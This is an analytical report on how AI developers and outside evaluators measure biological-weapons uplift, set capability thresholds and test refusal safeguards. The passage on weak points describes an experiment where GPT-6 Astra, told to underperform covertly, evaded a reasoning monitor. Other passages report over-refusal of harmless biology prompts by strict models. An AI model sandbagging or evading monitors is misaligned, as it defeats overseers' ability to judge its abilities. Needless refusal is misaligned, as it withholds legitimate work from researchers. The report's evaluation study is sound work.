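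The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the AI group completed it slightly less often, because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. Combining tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory work in general, but misleading if it helps with some skills and hinders others. Mid-2025 AI models probably gave novices modest help, but the size of that help is uncertain.

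### The pilot at Los Alamos

Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory published a much smaller trial in December 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

Three people with AI and one without it finished on their first attempt. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have had at least three of the four successes about one time in four by chance. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports four successes with AI and three without, but also says that one more person succeeded in each group, which would make only two without AI. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the results do not show what people could do alone.

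The Los Alamos team found its task too easy for the comparison group, while Active Site's core sequence was too hard for almost everyone. Both problems make uplift difficult to detect, and researchers may not discover them until they have tested the task on many people.

The team concluded that trials of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. It prefers to observe closely how people use AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Observations like this can show where AI helps or fails, but developers also need to know how much it helps. Active Site's trial shows that researchers can collect both kinds of evidence.

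### The computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

The AI users were about three and a half times as accurate as the comparison group, which is a large effect. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Chan and colleagues repeat the paper's description.

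On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the internet group scored slightly higher. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of AI's advantage.

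The study has weaknesses that its interval does not reflect. Only ten people took the written tests, each switching between AI and the internet from one task to the next. The researchers assigned people at random only for the coding tasks, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes both this study and Active Site's as randomised controlled trials. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have used AI better than most beginners.

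The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some may have rejected correct ones. Participants using AI were also overconfident. They scored only about 45% when they said they were completely certain, so an equally overconfident attacker would often be wrong without knowing it.

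### Why computer and laboratory results differ

A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This would explain why participants valued YouTube so much.

The comparison groups also differed in how much they could do with web searches alone, and AI has less room to help when searching already works. SecureBio's virology test excludes questions that a web search can answer, so people with only the internet were bound to score badly. Active Site's participants, however, could find videos and published procedures for much of their work, and more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells.

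AI may help much less when the user has to define the problem, even if the work is digital. On a computer task that involved designing pieces of DNA, novices in the Scale AI study averaged 0.78 out of 1 with AI and 0.17 without it. Active Site's participants used models from the same period to choose pieces of DNA and materials for joining them, and got many wrong answers. The Scale AI participants could program and had a precisely worded problem, whereas Active Site's had to work out what to ask.

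### Trials run by developers

The first prominent trials, in 2024, tested written plans and found little benefit from AI, but their results are weak evidence about current models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares many of these studies ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It reports that RAND compared plans from 15 small teams and found no significant benefit from having a language model as well as web access. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant.

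Anthropic has since reported larger effects on written plans. In a 2025 trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The result for Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. But a ratio does not show whether the plans would have worked. A score that rises from 10% to 25% and one that rises from 30% to 75% both give a ratio of 2.5, but the second plan ends up with far fewer faults.

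More recent Anthropic trials have included experts. Biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

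These trials do not test whether experts achieve more in the laboratory with AI, and no wet-lab trial with experts appears to have been published. Anthropic's wet-lab trial had only eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Active Site has suggested extending its method to other skill levels, such as doctoral students. Expert trials matter because experts may make better use of a model's advice than novices do. METR (2026) warns that such trials will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

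Developers' reports often leave out details that readers need to interpret the numbers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. At least one complained that system cards may not say whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees discussed 16 trials, three of which they did not expect to publish because of security or commercial concerns. If disappointing or alarming results are more likely to stay private, the published trials give a distorted picture.

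### Cost, timing and skill with AI

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in METR's account that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since one well-known set of biology questions cost more, an estimated $2.9 million. But developers can rerun a question test on each new model, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

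This makes it hard for trials to keep up with AI. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial, and participants received two of them. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI's best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has since risen well above that of o3, a model available when the trial began.

Paskov and colleagues regard changes to a model during a trial as the problem most specific to AI. A developer can alter a model or its filters without telling the researchers, who then measure a mixture of versions. If everyone receives the change at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result no longer describes any single model. Their interviewees proposed that developers keep a fixed version available until the trial ends.

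Participants' skill with AI matters too. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that a beginner who struggled with AI today might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can test people's AI skills beforehand and balance the groups by skill, or provide more training. They also need to decide whether they are measuring what people can do with AI now or what they could do after years of using it. The interviewees thought that researchers often confuse these two questions.

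The guidance suggests ways to keep AI out of the comparison group, such as restricted laptops and separate schedules. Researchers can also offer an amnesty at the end to participants who admit they cheated. To address unrepresentative tasks, the interviewees suggest that several organisations help build a shared library of tasks. Two people who wrote the guidance also worked on the Active Site trial, which already used some of these methods, so that trial is not an independent test of the advice.

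No single trial can cover every route to harm, even with better methods. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so its trial cannot show whether AI would help an attacker obtain them. But a determined attacker could spend far longer than the trial's eight weeks learning to use AI, or build tools around it. Donoughe expects uplift trials to overestimate performance in some ways and to "badly underestimate" it in others.

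METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check what cheaper tests of each new model indicate. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once the researchers have recruited participants. But the plan assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which a developer cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

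Regular trials would also have to be more sensitive than the first. After learning Active Site's results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial with the same size and tasks would probably miss an improvement that small.

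## Capability thresholds and how results are judged against them

To decide what test scores and trial results mean for a model's release, the leading companies define capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world, so no single test measures it directly. OpenAI therefore also sets indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular tests that it treats as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

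### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also has two, one for known ("non-novel") weapons and one for novel weapons. Google DeepMind has one, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes from the company's September 2025 framework. All five thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

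| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole process of making a regulated or new one |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
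| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Developing new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The three lower thresholds describe much the same danger but measure harm differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no figure for known weapons. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. To apply that threshold strictly, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whereas OpenAI only has to judge what a model would enable people to do.

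The companies also need a baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a date stops a developer from arguing that each new model is harmless because it adds little to the previous one.

Companies with similarly worded thresholds have reached different conclusions about their models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records that Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower threshold in May 2025, and that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in capability, or Google DeepMind may have wanted stronger evidence before declaring a threshold crossed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which,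 because each company ran its own tests.

All three companies' frameworks link thresholds to stronger safeguards. OpenAI requires protection against misuse before it releases a model rated High, and tight security to prevent the model's theft. At its threshold for known weapons, Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as those it introduced when it first classified a model at that level, access controls for trusted users and a continuing search for ways around its safeguards. Google DeepMind notes that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

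The companies' plans differ more at the higher thresholds. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's written policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

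OpenAI's policy may be less strict in practice than its wording suggests. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, but still released it in September 2026 with encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation and wider monitoring. A Critical classification in biology would therefore not necessarily prevent a model's release.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing a model that its framework covers, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a wet-lab trial. It then advises on whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence,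 so no fixed number of passed tests places a model at the High capability threshold.

OpenAI uses four question-based tests for the High threshold because it believes one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The table gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold | Above threshold? |
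|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Yes |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Only after adjustment |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Yes |

GPT-6 Astra passed two of the four tests before adjustment and three after it. The tacit-knowledge result looks more solid than the large adjustment suggests, because the model would have reached 80% by correctly answering ten of the 16 questions it refused. Unless those questions were much harder than the rest, the model probably had the knowledge to pass.

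OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by following its own framework more closely. The framework calls for testing a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals, and for making a separate version if necessary. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for most of its Critical-level tests, but the version that produced the published tacit-knowledge score refused more than a quarter of the questions.

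The three passes are also weaker evidence than they seem because OpenAI may retire two of the tests, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, as saturated. That would leave one clear pass in virology and one clear failure on ProtocolQA. The virology result has outside support from SecureBio's own run of the test.

### Why OpenAI treats the model as High

As a precaution, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High and applies the safeguards for that level. The test results make it plausible that the model can help a novice create a biological threat, but OpenAI has not established that it can. OpenAI adds that further wet-lab studies may eventually lead it to change the classification.

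OpenAI has used this approach since 2025. In the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards anyway.

The case for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If OpenAI wrongly classifies a model as High, biologists encounter unnecessary refusals and some legitimate research slows down. If it wrongly decides a model is safe, anyone can use the model without adequate safeguards until the company notices the mistake. Wet-lab trials take too long to settle the question before a release, and Active Site's trial used models more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

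The drawback is that a precautionary classification can last indefinitely. OpenAI has not specified what trial result would confirm that a model is High or justify removing the label. This matters little for the public's protection, since the same safeguards apply whether a High classification is precautionary or confirmed. But a series of High classifications does not show that AI has made novices dangerous.

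### Ruling out Critical

OpenAI based its four design tests for the Critical threshold on the assumption that designing something new is one of the main obstacles even for experts. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical but should keep the High safeguards in place.

This inference is sounder than the one from question tests to High. If an attacker needs several abilities, a model that lacks one is unlikely to provide everything the attacker needs, whereas a model that has one may still lack the others. Poor design scores are therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra could not help an expert develop a new threat, if the tests measure the right kind of design and the scores reflect the model's full ability.

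They are much weaker evidence on the other half of the Critical definition, which covers a model that completes the whole process of making a threat without human help. The model would not have to design anything new, because the threat may already exist. None of the four tests covers laboratory work from start to finish. OpenAI began to address this in November with the simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that test has no indicative threshold yet.

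The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set those for its three new design tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the test on the evolution of a virus and plasmids, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations that had recurred in other parts of the experiment. It calls all these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. GPT-6 Astra fell well short on the new tests, so small changes to the thresholds would not have altered the verdict, but such changes could matter for a later model that comes closer to passing.

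### Anthropic's judgements on Claude

Anthropic weighs the evidence for each model to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and publishes its reasoning. It does not tie thresholds to particular scores because, it says, AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will be decisive. It often calls the non-novel threshold CB-1 and the novel one CB-2.

The wording of these thresholds has made them hard to apply. In April 2026, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic conceded in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that "many models already" gave such help on a literal reading. Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also found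 the lower threshold too vague to apply with confidence.

Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 to describe the threat better. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace the rare specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic's policy puts their number at perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and gives the example of a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities but no such specialist. The revised threshold requires more help from the model but less severe harm, since it covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond that.

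The change in definition may already have affected Anthropic's judgment of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to meeting the part of the old definition that dealt with help. Anthropic had announced its objections to the old wording before it assessed Mythos 5, so it did not invent them to excuse that model. Even so, a threshold offers less assurance if the company can redefine it as its models approach it.

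Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. The same month, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached the non-novel threshold, as it had Claude Opus 5. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either.

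Anthropic's safeguards do not follow directly from these verdicts. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it did not think its models had crossed the higher threshold. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that several states probably have active weapons programmes that a powerful model could accelerate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

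Outsiders have found the evidence for these judgements hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on tests in which people examined the model at length. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for the novel-weapons threshold since May 2026. Other people cannot rerun the specialists' conversations with the model or see how close the decision was, although specialists may be the best judges of whether a model can replace a specialist.

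In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If models improve steadily, results that get closer and closer to the threshold give a developer time to prepare, but a large jump could take a model from well below the threshold to well above it in one generation.

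A similar jump has happened in cybersecurity. On a test of analysing finished software without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the problems within four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2%. OpenAI recognised during development that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model. Tests can therefore detect a jump once a model exists, but they are much less useful for predicting it before training, when a developer would need to start work on safeguards that take months to build.

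### Weak points in the method

OpenAI's High threshold is about what a novice can do, but none of its four tests includes novice participants. The tests also cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that most existing evaluations cover planning and laboratory knowledge, while there are no agreed tests for the later stages of an attack.

The thresholds are conventions too. OpenAI usually sets them at the 80th percentile of experts, but the danger doesn't jump at that point. For the virology test, OpenAI used the 78th-percentile score, rounded up slightly. GPT-6 Astra exceeded that threshold so easily that the choice made no difference. But on ProtocolQA, a threshold about nine points lower would have changed the result from three passes out of four to four.

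Anthropic has had the same difficulty with uplift trials. It once treated a doubling of experts' scores as a warning sign, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell just short of that threshold. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that both results could be due to chance because the trials had so few participants.

Developers have good reason to retire a test that every new model passes, or one that a model can pass by a trick, but a later model's verdict may then differ because the tests changed. OpenAI reduced this problem in September by reporting results from two retired design tests one last time beside those from their replacements. Readers can then see whether the change of tests would have changed the verdict on the same model.

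A model could also hide its abilities. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, and a monitor that read its reasoning then caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Because GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that it held back on the biology tests. However, hidden ability would undermine the verdict that a model is below Critical in particular, because that verdict depends on low scores.

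Outside reviewers have little power over capability thresholds or how results are judged against them. OpenAI promises to work with third-party evaluators if it decides a model warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra appear in the system card, but OpenAI attached no indicative thresholds to SecureBio's agent tasks, so a high score on one of them had no agreed consequence. SecureBio can publish its disagreement, but it cannot classify a model as High or delay a release.

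OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

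### Proposals for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum standard for all companies, which each could exceed if it wished. Its starting point is a formula for risk:

Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm from a successful attack. To succeed, an attacker must complete several stages, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

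Suppose an attack has four stages. The first mainly requires information and has a 50% chance of success, while the other three require physical work and have a 10% chance each. The overall chance of success is 0.05%. An AI model that makes the first stage certain to succeed doubles this to 0.1%. A model that instead raises one of the physical stages from 10% to 50% multiplies the original 0.05% by five, to 0.25%.

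The paper would require the uplift to be concentrated at the stages that hold attackers back, because a model could cross a threshold that counted any doubling of risk just by answering questions well. Experts would estimate the uplift at each of those stages and how sure they were, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th-percentile result exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling of the attackers' chance of success.

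The calculation also has to include alternative routes. If an attacker can complete a stage in either of two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Counting only one route would underestimate the risk.

The proposal is not ready for use. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates it needs, and no single existing biological evaluation covers the whole process, has been validated across the field and still distinguishes between strong models. Using the formula requires people to state their assumptions, but its answer would still depend on expert opinion, however precise it looked.

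*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is closer to something a company could use now. It gives common definitions for uplift studies. For biology, a non-expert has taken at least one relevant college course but has no biology degree. The attacks under study must aim for at least 100 casualties. Uplift counts as "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

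The researchers tried these definitions in a study of attack plans. Some participants had only public tools, some had an AI model, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field, the model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer that had looked only at the quality of the instructions would have reached a more alarming conclusion.

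These definitions do not fit every company's thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold, for instance, covers people with science degrees, so a study that excludes biology graduates would leave out some of the people Anthropic is concerned about. The study also tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Most of the authors worked for Amazon, which has an interest in where the industry sets its thresholds.

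### The case for developer discretion

A fixed rule can be too lenient or too strict. If a regulator had classified models as High only when they passed three of OpenAI's four tests on raw scores, GPT-6 Astra would not have been classified as High. OpenAI could be more cautious because it was free to weigh the evidence. It could also drop the flawed protein-binding test on its own authority, whereas an official rulebook might have kept the test in use for years.

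Developers also argue that one company cannot make the world safe by following a strict rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 and now argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

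This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause, but it also supports common rules, because a standard that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic accepts this point and thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether each case is good enough.

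## Testing whether safeguards refuse the right requests

Once a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards, reviewers have to check that they work. They test safeguards separately from ability because refusals hide how capable a model is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio measured ability with OpenAI's filters disabled, then tested the model's refusals after its limited release. Reviewers need both results to judge the risk, because a model that answers every dangerous question poses little threat if its answers are wrong, and a very capable model may be safe to release if it reliably refuses to give the few dangerous answers.

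A test of safeguards has to measure both how often they let dangerous requests through and how often they block harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if it were tested only on dangerous requests.

Over-refusal affects many people because nearly all questions about biology have a legitimate purpose. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests but also 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

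### How BioTIER works

SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, measures both whether models answer requests they should refuse and whether they refuse requests they should answer. The test has 542 prompts in three tiers, all written by hand by 15 specialists with doctorates (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). A prompt entered the test only if reviewers agreed on it over three rounds.

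| Tier | Content | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

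The "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses. The "permit" score is the share of the 144 prompts in the third tier that it answers. The specialists varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts so that a model could not score well just by reacting to alarming words.

Each model receives every prompt ten times, each time as a single message without tools. If the developer's filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. An answer with a warning still counts as an answer, and a vague reply that avoids the point counts as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

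The graders do not check whether an answer is correct or useful. A low refusal score therefore shows that a model will discuss dangerous subjects, but its answers might not help an attacker.

A high permit score is harder to achieve than it sounds because ten of the 24 themes in the harmless tier are close to the boundary with dangerous material, where a safeguard is most likely to make mistakes. A permit score of 85% therefore does not mean that a model refuses 15% of ordinary biology questions.

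### Results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most models had permit scores above 98%. The table shows some of these results, along with those from SecureBio's separate test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
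| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-oss 120B (best open-weight model) | 47.1% | About 98% or more |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% is hard to interpret without a breakdown by tier. A model that refused every prompt in the top tier and answered every prompt in the middle one would score 63%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes might mostly concern research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. But they might instead include many of the most dangerous topics, which would be much more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused less than the strictest models, which score over 90%.

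The strictest models were all versions of Claude, and they also refused harmless prompts most often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that developers can still make models safer without making them refuse more harmless requests. Its best example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two tests with almost no change in its permit score. This is good evidence that a model in the middle of the range can improve this way, but no model that refused over 90% of the dangerous prompts came close to answering all the harmless ones.

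Some of the strict models were much better than others at refusing dangerous prompts while still answering harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the dangerous prompts, 1.5 percentage points fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but answered at least ten points more of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so defining that boundary more precisely might allow models to answer many of them. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

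A model with a high overall score can still have a gap in one subject. One theme, which the paper does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Developers can fix such a gap once they know about it, but they would not find it from an overall score of 95%.

An attacker can also try another model after a refusal. The least cautious model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio concludes that the strictest safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, and it estimates that these models are about four months behind the leading closed ones. Its conclusion about safeguards depends on how good the permissive models' answers are,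 which BioTIER does not measure. Many of the permissive models were older or smaller, so they may have given poor advice. A strict safeguard on the most capable model still keeps attackers from getting the best help while that model stays ahead.

BioTIER also leaves out long conversations, languages other than English and jailbreaks, though SecureBio plans to add all three. A model could refuse nearly every prompt in the test and still comply when a user kept trying. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, but Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in choosing the prompts or analysing the results.

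### How safeguards change after release

Developers can change a model's filters at any time without releasing a new model. This mattered when Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first test, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refuse score in May | Refuse score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
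| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

In May, Grok 4.20 looked far stricter than Gemini 3.1 Pro, leading by almost 35 points. By July, it was more than five points behind. Comparing one model's May result with the other's July result would therefore have reflected when each was tested as much as how the models differed.

The type of refusal helps explain the changes. In the first test, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. In the second, a filter produced nearly all of them, which suggests that Google had added a filter or made an existing one stricter.

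SecureBio began running BioTIER regularly in October 2026. The largest change so far is in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, equivalent to permitting about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. Its refuse score stayed near 99%. The change matches Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce wrongful blocks. Safety worsened in xAI's Grok 4.7, whose refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. SecureBio attributes both changes to the filters around the models.

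Even after its improvement, Claude Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of the harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the earlier study. Marshall and colleagues had described over-refusal as a problem in only a minority of models. That may still be true, but the minority includes one of the most capable models available, and over-refusal in that model had become worse.

A system card describes a model's safeguards at or shortly before launch. Its results, like those of any single test, should be dated because they may no longer hold a few weeks later. Safeguard results can go out of date faster than capability results, since a developer can adjust a filter overnight but usually has to train a model further to change what it knows. Regular outside testing can reveal weakened safeguards and also show when a company has kept a promise to block fewer legitimate users.

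### The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals

SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on a hazardous agent task with OpenAI's external filters off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of the requests under the same conditions.

In some runs, the early version replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and continued to help. SecureBio considered this only partly reassuring, because the user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous material.

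After SecureBio's report, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request with the filters off. In the production versions, the filters blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user could not have told whether the model had one working layer of protection or two.

The second layer, the model's trained refusals, matters because filters sometimes fail. Suppose each layer misses 5% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent. Only 0.25% would then get past both. If the trained refusals stopped just 2.1% of requests, as in the early version, about 4.9% would get through, nearly 20 times as many. In practice, the same disguise might get a request past both layers, so the second layer probably adds less protection than this calculation suggests. But it is the only one of the two that remains if someone gets round the filters or OpenAI turns them off for approved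 users.

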